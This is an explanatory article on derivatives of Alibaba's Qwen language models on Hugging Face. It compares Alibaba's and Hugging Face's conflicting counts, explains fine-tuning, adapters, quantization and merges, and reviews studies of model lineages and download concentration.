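# Models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the count of 200,000 on Hugging Face

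## What a Qwen derivative is and what was announced in January 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions or write code. Some also handle images, audio or video. Alibaba lets anyone download many of these models, and outside developers publish modified versions, called derivatives. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Qwen had passed 200,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, and at least one Chinese outlet called Qwen the first open model in the world to reach that number.

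### The January reports

The first figure to circulate that month was lower. On 13 January, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported 700 million downloads, nearly 400 released models and "more than 180,000 derivative versions", citing the Qwen team (*Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads*, 2026). Xinhua added that Qwen's downloads in December 2025 had exceeded those of the next eight developers combined, including Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. According to *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026), the consultancy AIBase had published that comparison a few days earlier, using Hugging Face data.

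Nine days later, on 22 January, KrASIA's brief *Qwen tops global open-source models* reported much higher totals of more than 200,000 derivatives and over one billion downloads. It said developers were adding about 200 new Qwen-based models a day in fields such as robotics and translation. KrASIA cited Hugging Face for its figures, while Xinhua had cited Alibaba's own team.

The clearest claim that Qwen was first is in Chinese, near the end of a 27 January article about a new Alibaba model, *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), by 量子位 (QbitAI). In translation, the outlet wrote that the number of derivative models (衍生模型) of Alibaba's Qwen series had passed 200,000, making it the first open-source large model in the world to reach this goal. 量子位 attributed this to "the latest data" from Hugging Face, without naming a publication. The same day, Song repeated both totals in English for the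 Chinese outlet Jiemian News, in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*. Song wrote that Qwen ranked first among open models, which is a different claim from having reached 200,000 first.

Alibaba Group had already reported more than 180,000 derivatives on Hugging Face as of 31 October 2025 in its *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results and Interim Results*, filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange. The figure that Xinhua printed in mid-January was therefore at least ten weeks old, and the next 20,000 models did not all appear in nine days. Spread over the 82 days from the end of October to 21 January, they come to about 240 a day, which is close enough to KrASIA's 200 given how round all of these totals are.

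The claim to be first is plausible, at least by Alibaba's way of counting. In the same filing, published in November 2025, the company put Qwen's total at more than double that of the second player. A rival would have had to more than double its own total in under three months to reach 200,000 before Qwen. Hugging Face's own count of Qwen derivatives is lower, at 151,448 in August 2026, according to Constellation Research.

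The download totals are harder to reconcile. The World Internet Conference, an international body that Alibaba helped to found, gave a figure of more than 600 million in a November 2025 profile of Qwen. Xinhua reported 700 million on 13 January. Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) then reported that Qwen had passed one billion as of 21 January. Taken at face value, the last two figures imply 300 million downloads in eight days, or more than 37 million a day. 量子位 gave an average of 1.1 million a day, but this looks like a lifetime average, since one billion downloads over the roughly 900 days since Alibaba's first open release is about the same rate. Either the 700 million was also out of date or the two totals were counted differently, and neither Xinhua nor Alibaba explained the counting. The Alibaba announcement, filed in March, gives no derivative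 count in its passage on Qwen, so the 200,000 figure rests on the press reports and whatever Hugging Face data they were based on.

### Weights, repositories and model cards

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Qwen3 generation, has about four billion. When a user types a question, the software turns the text into numbers, combines these with the numbers in the file through layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, appends it and repeats. During training, the model makes predictions over a vast quantity of text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers in the file each time it predicts badly. The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters and their trained values are its weights, though people use the two words almost interchangeably.

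Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so Qwen3-4B takes up about eight gigabytes. Anyone who has that file can run the model on their own machine and alter it. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights. Alibaba and most of the press say "open source", a looser term here because a company can publish the weights without the training data.

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a site for storing and sharing these files. Each model there is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history and an address made up of the owner's name and the model's name, such as Qwen/Qwen3-4B. The repository holds the weights, some configuration files and a model card, a page where the uploader describes what the model does and how they made it. In a block of labels at the top of the card, the uploader can also add tags and name the parent model, the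 existing model whose weights they started from.

Hugging Face counts repositories, and anyone with an account can create one. A student's weekend experiment and a hospital's carefully tested system each add one to the total. A developer who publishes the same model in two file formats may add two. A company that adapts Qwen3-4B and keeps the result on its own servers adds nothing. The total also excludes derivatives published only on ModelScope, Alibaba's own sharing platform. The Qwen team's page for Qwen3 directs developers to both sites.

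### How one parent gets many derivatives

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about Brazilian tax law, and starts from Qwen3-4B.

The direct route is a **fine-tune**, in which the developer continues training the model on a few thousand tax questions with good answers. All four billion weights may change, most of them slightly. The result is a new file of about eight gigabytes that behaves much like Qwen3-4B but is better at tax questions and possibly a little worse at other things.

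Changing every weight takes a lot of memory, so many developers train an **adapter** instead. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are stored in large tables called matrices. The developer leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 2,560 columns, it holds about 10.5 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 106,496 numbers, about one per cent as many. The developer can upload just the thin matrices, but they don't work on their own, so a user also has to download Qwen3-4B and combine them with it.

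A **quantized version** is the same model stored less precisely. With four bits per weight instead of 16, each weight can take only 16 different values, and the software keeps a scaling factor for each small group of weights to reduce the error. This shrinks Qwen3-4B from eight gigabytes to a little over two, so it fits on a cheap laptop, but it usually loses some accuracy. Alibaba also quantizes its own models. Qwen's Hugging Face page lists a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, and a copy with eight bits per weight, which at one point had more downloads than the original (79,600 versus 57,900).

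A **merge** combines the weights of two or more models. If one person has fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on tax law and another has fine-tuned it on Portuguese, a third can average each pair of corresponding weights, equally or in some other proportion. This can work because both models started from the same model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the same position in the other. Merging takes minutes and requires no training data, but the third person has to test the result to find out whether it is any good.

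**Distillation** means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. For example, a developer might have a much larger model write thousands of answers about tax law, then train Qwen3-4B on them. The result is a Qwen derivative because its weights began as Qwen's, even if the larger model came from another company. If the developer instead has Qwen3-4B write the answers and trains a tiny Google model on them, the result is a derivative of Google's model, because it contains none of Qwen's weights.

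Derivatives can also have derivatives. Once the tax model is on Hugging Face, someone else may publish four-bit, five-bit and eight-bit versions of it for people with different computers. One training run would then have led to four repositories.

People sometimes shorten the January claim to "200,000 fine-tunes", but the reports referred to derivative models, which include quantized copies and merges that nobody trained further. These are a visible part of the total. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, in the passage that Constellation Research quotes, ranks an account called Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth repackages other developers' models as quantized copies and builds that are ready for fine-tuning, many of them from Qwen. Such copies are useful, and may determine whether someone with an ordinary computer can use a model at all. But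 anyone who assumes that each of the 200,000 derivatives was a separate effort to teach Qwen something new will overestimate how much training went on.

### The generations of Qwen

Alibaba published its first open-weight models, Qwen-7B and a chat version, in August 2023, according to *Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey*, a timeline on the company's own news site, Alizila. The "7B" stands for seven billion parameters, and most Qwen names follow that pattern. By February 2025, according to the same timeline, Qwen had more than 90,000 derivatives, already ahead of Meta's Llama, which until then had been the usual choice for building them.

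Qwen2.5 arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI's database entry *Qwen2.5-Coder-32B* gives 18 September as the release date of that coding model. Qwen3, the generation that includes Qwen3-4B, followed on 29 April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba described all the Qwen3 models as open source. Every model in the January count descends from Qwen3 or an earlier generation. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had come out only the night before 量子位 and Song wrote about it and repeated the 200,000 figure. It has over a trillion parameters, and Alibaba offered it through its apps and its cloud service.

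Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026. By August the team had reached Qwen3.8 and was preparing to release a model that previewed Qwen4's design, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026).

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, the first Qwen4 model, on 16 November 2026. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, does not have open weights, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Customers can pay to query it over the internet, but without the weights nobody outside Alibaba can quantize it or merge it with other models. A Chinese news flash from the same day, 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, added that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow with open weights.

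The first of those, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for running on the user's own hardware. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about three billion of them at each step, which is what "A3B" means. All 35 billion must still fit in memory. At 16 bits each they need 70 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card has. At four bits each they need about 17.5, and according to the headline of *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026), in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), a card with 24 gigabytes can run the model. So most people who try it at home will probably run a quantized derivative from the start.

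## How many Qwen derivatives there are

Alibaba and Hugging Face disagree by a factor of two on how many Qwen derivatives there are. In mid-August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448, and a day later Alibaba's figure was more than 300,000. The January total of 200,000 is part of the same disagreement. On Hugging Face's stricter count, Qwen was still reported only as "above 170,000" at the start of December. Each quantized copy of Qwen4 that people upload will add one to the total.

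### The published totals

In the spring edition of its regular review of open models, published on 17 March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) gave two totals for Qwen. The derivative count, which covers models that Hugging Face attributes to a Qwen parent, was "more than 113,000". The tag count, which includes every model that tags Qwen, was above 200,000.

The figure of 151,448 is also a derivative count. It comes from a passage in Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), published on 14 August, that Constellation Research quotes. Bloomberg reported Alibaba's figure a day later in Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026), which attributed it to an emailed company statement. The newest count, from the autumn edition of Hugging Face's report, is more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese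 news article of 1 December.

| Published | Who gave the figure | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alibaba, in its stock exchange filing | more than 180,000 | Derivatives on Hugging Face at 31 October |
| 27 November 2025 | Alibaba Cloud, through the World Internet Conference | over 170,000 | Derivatives, no platform named |
| 13 January 2026 | The Qwen team, through Xinhua | more than 180,000 | Derivatives, no platform named |
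| 22 January 2026 | Hugging Face, according to KrASIA | more than 200,000 | Derivatives, no method given |
| 17 March 2026 | Hugging Face | more than 113,000 | Derivative count |
| 17 March 2026 | Hugging Face | over 200,000 | Tag count |
| 14 August 2026 | Hugging Face, through Constellation Research | 151,448 | Derivative count |
| 15 August 2026 | Alibaba, through Rai | more than 300,000 | Derivatives, no platform named |
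| 1 December 2026 | Hugging Face, through 凤凰网 | more than 170,000 | Derivatives built on Qwen |

Alibaba's own figures don't rise consistently over time. The World Internet Conference profile of late November has a lower total than the filing gave for the end of October, presumably because its writer used an older number. Hugging Face's count passed 170,000 about a year later.

### How Hugging Face attributes a model to Qwen

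The derivative count depends on what uploaders write. When an uploader names a parent model at the top of the model card, Hugging Face turns the entry into a tag. In a set of Hugging Face listings from August 2026, for example, one adapter has the tag `base_model:adapter:Qwen/Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct`. The tag identifies the kind of derivative and its parent, a Qwen2.5 chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. The adapter counts as a derivative even though it had no downloads when the listing was made.

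Uploaders sometimes fill in the parent tag incorrectly or leave it out. Another adapter in the same listings has a parent tag that contains only a folder path beginning `/cache/models/`, apparently from the machine where the developer trained it, so the tag doesn't connect the adapter to a model family. A third upload, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model called LuminoLex, has no parent tag and could be an original model or a derivative of almost any other. If either was built on Qwen, a count that relies on parent tags misses it.

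Ordinary tags are looser because uploaders can type almost anything. Unsloth's *Qwen4-35B-A3B-GGUF*, a quantized version of the model that Alibaba released on 4 December, has the tags "qwen" and "conversational" as well as the name of a quantization technique. If a developer tags a Qwen derivative "qwen" but leaves the parent field empty, it appears only in the tag count. But the tag count can also include models with no Qwen weights, such as a small Google model that someone trained on Qwen's answers and tagged "qwen" to acknowledge their source.

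In March about 87,000 models had a Qwen tag but no recognised Qwen parent, roughly 77 for every 100 that had one. Hugging Face did not list the tags it had searched for or estimate how many of these models were real derivatives. The count of models with a recognised parent is therefore safer to quote, but it is probably too low.

### Copies of copies, and copies on ModelScope

A four-bit copy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B is derived directly from the fine-tune and only indirectly from Qwen3-4B. It counts towards Qwen's total only if Hugging Face includes indirect derivatives.

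The August ranking suggests that Hugging Face credits each derivative to the owner of its immediate parent. Google ranked second with 82,506 derivatives, and Unsloth ranked third. Meta had about 58,000, based on a statement quoted by Constellation Research that Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, so Unsloth's total must be between 58,000 and 82,500. One account is unlikely to have uploaded that many models itself. Most of them are probably models that other people built on Unsloth's repackaged copies. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of Qwen3-4B would then add one to Unsloth's total and perhaps nothing to Qwen's.

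Crediting Unsloth's models to the developers of the original models could raise Qwen's total substantially. Hugging Face wrote only that "many" of Unsloth's builds extend the Qwen ecosystem. As an illustration, if half of the models credited to Unsloth descend from Qwen and none is already in Qwen's total, the August figure would rise from 151,448 to between 180,000 and 193,000. Google's and Meta's totals would also rise, since Unsloth repackages their models too.

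A model's descent can be traced further back than its immediate parent. A dataset on Hugging Face has a row for Unsloth's copy of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 model on the outputs of its own, much larger R1. The row lists DeepSeek's version as the parent and "Qwen" in a separate column. It is unclear from the passage with the 151,448 figure whether Hugging Face did anything similar for its total.

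Hugging Face's totals leave out derivatives on ModelScope, but Alibaba's August total may well include them. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), a China Daily article on the website of China's trade promotion council, gives a figure of 151,448 derivatives "on Hugging Face alone", which implies that the 300,000 covers more than one platform. But it attributes the larger number only to "the data". *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) attributes that number to the Qwen team, and neither article gives a separate figure for ModelScope. Adding the two sites' totals together would count some models twice, because a developer can upload the same derivative to both.

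### What the daily rate implies

Hugging Face also published a growth rate of roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day over the first seven months of 2026, according to the passage in Constellation Research. That agrees with the 200 a day that KrASIA reported in January.

At 200 new derivatives a day, Qwen would take 100 days to go from 180,000 to 200,000. The lower total dated from the end of October, which left 82 days to reach 200,000, enough for 16,400 new derivatives. Qwen would therefore have needed about 183,600 at the end of October, which is consistent with "more than 180,000".

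If the August total describes the end of July, subtracting the same 180 to 210 models a day over the year's first 212 days leaves roughly 107,000 to 113,000 derivatives on 1 January. By 22 January, when KrASIA reported more than 200,000, there would have been between 112,000 and 117,000, so the January announcement can't have been based on this count.

At these rates, the derivative count should have reached 123,000 to 127,000 by 17 March, but Hugging Face gave "more than 113,000". That could mean a higher number, but a simpler explanation is that the data were some weeks old. The count would have passed 113,000 between 31 December and the end of January, and much of the March review is about 2025.

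If the tag count in that review was equally old, it had passed 200,000 by about January, when KrASIA and the Chinese outlet 量子位 cited Hugging Face for a figure of more than 200,000 derivatives. No other published Hugging Face figure from that time comes near 200,000, so the January announcement was probably based on something close to the tag count. This evidence is circumstantial, and a dated tag count from January would help to check it.

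This reconstruction assumes that Hugging Face attributed models to Qwen the same way in March and August, which it may not have done. In March it wrote that about half of all models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads. In August the share was 85.6 per cent, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the summer review by the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻. The number of public models grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of the year. Even if half of the older models and all of the new ones had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have reached only 59 per cent. Hugging Face must have changed how it calculated this share, and it may have changed how it calculated other figures.

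Hugging Face's three derivative counts are consistent with fairly steady growth, though. Adding 180 to 210 derivatives a day from the end of July gives 173,000 to 177,000 by the end of November, and Hugging Face's published figure for the autumn was "more than 170,000".

### Why Alibaba's totals are higher

Alibaba's numbers vary because some are out of date, but that does not explain why they are so high, since the Qwen family keeps growing and an old figure would be too low.

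Models on other platforms don't explain Alibaba's early totals either, because its October 2025 figure of more than 180,000 was explicitly for Hugging Face. If developers were already adding 180 to 210 models a day that autumn, the derivative count at the end of October was only about 94,000 to 102,000, and Alibaba was reporting nearly twice as many. The natural explanation is that Alibaba counted more loosely, and the tag count is about the right size. The growth in Alibaba's total between October and January, about 240 a day, also fits. It is slightly faster than the growth in the derivative count, as one would expect if some uploaders leave the parent field blank.

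The August total is harder to explain, because going from 200,000 on 22 January to 300,000 on 15 August means almost 490 new derivatives a day, more than twice Hugging Face's rate. If the tag count had kept the same proportion to the derivative count as in March, it would have been about 268,000 by then, which leaves more than 30,000 models unaccounted for. They could be on ModelScope, or the number of tagged models could have grown faster than the number with a named parent. Alibaba might also have changed how it counts between January and August. The company gave no breakdown of any of these totals, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

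For most purposes, it is sensible to quote 151,448 for August and "more than 170,000" for the end of November, describing both as counts of models on Hugging Face with a recognised Qwen parent. Anyone who quotes 200,000 or 300,000 should attribute the number to whoever announced it. The different series shouldn't go on the same graph, because a line from Alibaba's 200,000 in January to Hugging Face's 151,448 in August would falsely suggest that the number of Qwen derivatives had fallen by a quarter.

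### Whether Qwen was first to 200,000

No model family had reached 200,000 derivatives by mid-August 2026. Qwen was about 48,500 short. If it had 170,000 at the end of November and added 180 to 210 a day, it would reach 200,000 between late April and mid-May 2027, or somewhat sooner if the November total was well above 170,000.

No rival is close, however. This is how the August figures compare, with the totals for Meta and Llama worked out from the ratios that Hugging Face published:

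| Source of the parent models | Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen | 151,448 |
| Google | 82,506 |
| Meta, all models | about 58,000 |
| Meta's Llama family only | about 32,000 |

Hugging Face wrote in March that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. In August this was still true of Qwen alone, which had about 8 per cent more than their total of about 141,000. Alibaba said in a November 2025 filing that Qwen had more than twice as many as the second-placed family, while the August counts give it 1.8 times as many as Google. The two figures are nine months apart and probably use different methods, so they don't contradict each other outright.

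The claim that Qwen was first to 200,000 can only be true on a looser count, based on tags. Hugging Face gave a tag count for Qwen in March but none for its rivals. Llama is the main rival to check, because many unrelated developers copied its design and their models often have a "llama" tag too. Its tag count might therefore be much higher than its 32,000 derivatives. Reaching 200,000 would take more than six times that number, which seems unlikely but possible. Qwen's lead in derivatives is large and well documented, but nobody has published the comparison needed to show that it reached 200,000 first.

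### Repositories and downloads

Qwen derivatives made up about 5 per cent of the 2.96 million public models on Hugging Face in August. Their share of new models was higher in the first seven months of 2026, when they accounted for 180 to 210 of the roughly 2,500 models added each day, or 7 to 8 per cent.

Many of these are conversions. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer review, the site had 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If all the others are in the derivative count, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Creating a repository can also take little human effort. 凤凰网 reported that in September 2026, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face came from software that identified itself as an AI agent. That figure covers the whole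 site, including datasets and applications, so the share among Qwen derivatives could be quite different.

Alibaba's August statement also put Qwen's downloads above three billion, a total that CCPIT describes as cumulative. Hugging Face's review counted 2.045 billion, but only for the first seven months of 2026, as eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains. The two totals therefore cover different periods, although TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* treated the gap as a second case of Alibaba reporting more than the platform had recorded. TNW also noted that including every repository raises Hugging Face's figure only to 2.061 billion. Rai wrote that all three billion downloads came in the past six months, which is hard to reconcile with the one billion that Alibaba had already announced on 21 January. Starting from that billion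 and adding Hugging Face's daily average of about 9.6 million downloads up to mid-August gives almost exactly three billion. Downloads from Hugging Face alone could thus account for Alibaba's total, although both CCPIT and eWeek describe it as covering all platforms. Qwen's lead is much larger in downloads than in derivatives. Over the same seven months, Google's models had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face and Meta's had 227 million, so Qwen had more than three times as many as the two together. Downloads don't measure users, however, because a program that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time, and Hugging Face warned in March that automated systems inflate the totals for small models.

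## What studies of the repositories show

Hugging Face's totals count a derivative that nobody has downloaded the same as one with a million users. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a narrower count. It tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT by developers such as Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, and uses Hugging Face's parent tags to find the models built on them. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads. It also excludes copies in GGUF and a similar format, MLX, because these usually involve no new training. Most of the remaining models are fine-tunes and adapters with only a few downloads, some of which may be automated.

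On this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The French company Mistral had led in December 2023 with 57 per cent. Meta peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Chinese developers together had 70 per cent that month, nearly all of it from Qwen. February may have been unusually good for Qwen because Qwen3.5 had just come out. Lambert and Brand describe a slowly growing base of 40 per cent or more since May 2025.

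They write that Qwen became the main choice of parent model as early as June 2024, but their data have a spike in that month, which they attribute mostly to spam that got through the download filter. They also write that Meta led in derivatives in the second half of 2024. Qwen's lasting lead therefore probably began around the start of 2025, after the September 2024 release of Qwen2.5, which they call pivotal.

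The 69 per cent is also a share of a fairly narrow group, so it is much higher than Qwen's 7 to 8 per cent of all new models on Hugging Face. That wider total includes image and speech models and the many uploads with no declared parent.

### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models and used the parent tags to link each model to its declared parent. The links between an original model and its descendants form its family tree.

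One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 descendants. Of these, 18 list IBM's model as their parent: five fine-tunes and 13 quantized versions. The other 128 descend from two of the five fine-tunes. IBM's model therefore has 18 derivatives if each one is counted only towards its immediate parent, and 146 if the whole tree is counted. Qwen's total also depends on which method is used.

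The deepest trees reach nearly 40 generations, but most lines are much shorter. Counting only fine-tunes, Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 parent-child links, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each model in this count has a single parent, so about 21 per cent of the fine-tunes started from another fine-tune, and 6 per cent had at least two fine-tunes between them and the original.

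Alibaba publishes each size of Qwen as a separate base model, so Laufer and colleagues place Qwen models in many family trees. They treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, for example, as the roots of different trees. They list this as a limitation, but it makes sense for counting derivatives, since neither model is a modified copy of the other.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, repeated the exercise with 2,556,240 records from 3 February 2026. They looked for a parent tag first and then tried other fields, such as the configuration file that tells software which model an adapter belongs to. They found a parent for 750,495 models, or 29 per cent of the site. In one of their examples, Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, so a count based on parent tags can include some of Alibaba's own releases.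 A GGUF copy by another user descends from the chat model, and Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B has both the chat model and a Google image model as parents.

After cleaning the data, Wei and colleagues had a network of 685,139 models. The largest connected group contains 44 per cent of them, including Qwen1.5-7B and two much older language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The size of this group is not a measure of Qwen's influence, because a single merge with parents in two families is enough to connect all the models in both.

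Most derivatives are dead ends. Only 29,286 models in the network have both a parent and derivatives of their own, which is under 5 per cent of all the derivatives. For each of these, Wei and colleagues checked whether later developers built on it or went back to its parent. They took the models published in the next 90 days and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number built on the derivative alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. Suppose someone publishes a tax fine-tune of Qwen3-4B, and over the next 90 days three models build on the fine-tune, two on Qwen3-4B and one on both. The score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The actual average was −0.53, with the largest cluster near −1, so developers mostly went back to the parent.

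A low score is weak evidence about a derivative's quality. If Qwen3-4B attracts 500 new models in those 90 days, a fine-tune that attracts 20 scores −0.92, even though 20 is far more than most ever get. But the result helps explain why the count builds up around original releases like Qwen's rather than improved versions of them.

### How many are fine-tunes

Wei and colleagues also counted each kind of derivative across Hugging Face. None of these studies counts them for Qwen alone, so the last column below applies the site-wide shares to Hugging Face's August total for Qwen, 151,448.

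| Kind of derivative | Models across Hugging Face, February 2026 | Share | Qwen derivatives at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41% | 63,000 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37% | 56,000 |
| Quantized versions | 124,908 | 19% | 29,000 |
| Merges | 14,455 | 2% | 3,000 |

The real split for Qwen probably has more quantized versions and fewer adapters. The 28,531 GGUF versions counted in August would alone nearly equal the total in the quantized row, and GGUF is only one of several quantized formats. Adapters are also popular for image models. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children of any model in the data that Laufer and colleagues collected.

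Nearly four in five derivatives across Hugging Face involved some training. If that is even roughly true of Qwen, most of its derivatives did too.

### How little use most repositories get

The best data on use come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), in which Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, to reduce the effect of programs that fetch the same file repeatedly. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 (45 per cent) had reached 200 downloads, and these accounted for 97.6 per cent of all downloads.

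Several Hugging Face staff co-wrote this study, which is probably the source of the company's March figure that about half of the models on the site are rarely downloaded. The March review also states that the 200 most downloaded models take 49.6 per cent of downloads, but this looks like a misreading. Longpre and colleagues give that figure as the share of 2,875 models, which they chose by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Downloads are still very concentrated, though not quite as much as the review states.

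Downloads look more concentrated in the August data. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, about 44,000 repositories (1.5 per cent) account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and the other 2.9 million share the rest. Site-wide, 85.6 per cent of repositories in the August data had under 200 downloads. If the same share applied to the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, only about 22,000 would have reached 200. These sources don't give a separate figure for Qwen derivatives, which could be more or less popular than average.

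Some of the derivatives that people do use are just repackaged copies. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats had over 22 per cent of downloads, while Qwen's own account had 4.6 per cent. One four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had 0.9 per cent, about a fifth of the Qwen account's share. Lambert and Brand leave out copies made for local use, which gives a better measure of fine-tuning but excludes some of the most popular derivatives.

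### Automatic uploads

Some Qwen repositories exist because a program uploaded whatever its training run produced. Gensyn, a company that makes software for training models across many people's computers, runs a project called RL Swarm. Each participant's machine trains a small model and can upload the result under a randomly generated animal name. One Hugging Face account has six of these, with names such as "Qwen3-0.6B-Gensyn-Swarm-secretive_rapid_termite". Four started from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and two from Qwen3-0.6B. All six were last updated on 27 or 28 September, and each had two to four downloads. Another participant's page, which has 12 models, includes similar uploads from August 2025, with five and seven downloads.

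Hugging Face listings normally show downloads for the past month, so the lifetime figures may be higher. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone apart from the participant had much use for a particular "termite" model.

Many of these models may not be in Qwen's derivative count. Gensyn keeps its own copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the swarm, which its Hugging Face model card describes as an "unmodified version". Featherless, a company that hosts models, lists Gensyn's copy as the parent of one swarm model in *delist/gensyn-swarm-checkpoints* (2025). If Hugging Face credits each derivative to the owner of its immediate parent, that model counts towards Gensyn rather than Qwen, though it could still be in Qwen's tag count.

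Other accounts look automated too. One on Hugging Face had 411 models in September 2024. The ten most recent were all called "Qwen-Qwen1.5-1.8B" followed by a ten-digit number, which is the time of the run in seconds since the start of 1970. Some of these times are about half an hour apart, and none of the ten models had more than two downloads. A different account uploaded *Qwen-Qwen1.5-1.8B-1718951395*, an adapter of about three megabytes, on 21 June 2024, followed by *Qwen-Qwen1.5-1.8B-1718951791*, whose number is less than seven minutes later. Lambert and Brand attribute that month's spike to spam but don't name the accounts responsible. Uploads like these could have caused it.

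Filtering by a minimum number of downloads does not reliably remove such models. A third account on Hugging Face had 562 models with names like "task-1-Qwen-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct". The model with that name had 168 downloads, and a similar upload based on a Microsoft model had about 2,360. The names could come from coursework, a competition or a company's test system, and the downloads could come from a program that marks the entries.

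These few accounts were found by searching for them, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage. None of the repository studies separates coursework and test runs from other derivatives. The closest figure is from Laufer and colleagues, who found that about 30 per cent of derivatives across the site have a model card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". That is weak evidence of an automatic upload, since common training software writes a card by default and a careful researcher may not replace it.

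### Downloads by model size

In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75 per cent of downloads, and those with seven to nine billion alone account for a third. Qwen has 44 per cent of the downloads of models below 10 billion parameters. Among models above 250 billion, DeepSeek has 47 per cent.

Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size range, from 23 May 2026, show where Qwen is strong:

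| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Most downloaded Qwen model | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B (108 million) | the same | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct (206.8 million) | the same | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (152.4 million) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (133.8 million) | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b (68.3 million) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (37.6 million) | 4 |
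| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (21.6 million) | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct (15.3 million) | 3 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b (37.8 million) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (4.4 million) | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 (24.8 million) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.8 million) | 1 |

In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, including their quantized variants. All the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together had 32.8 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier analysis from the same project, found that five Qwen3 models had more downloads in December 2025 than those six companies' models combined.

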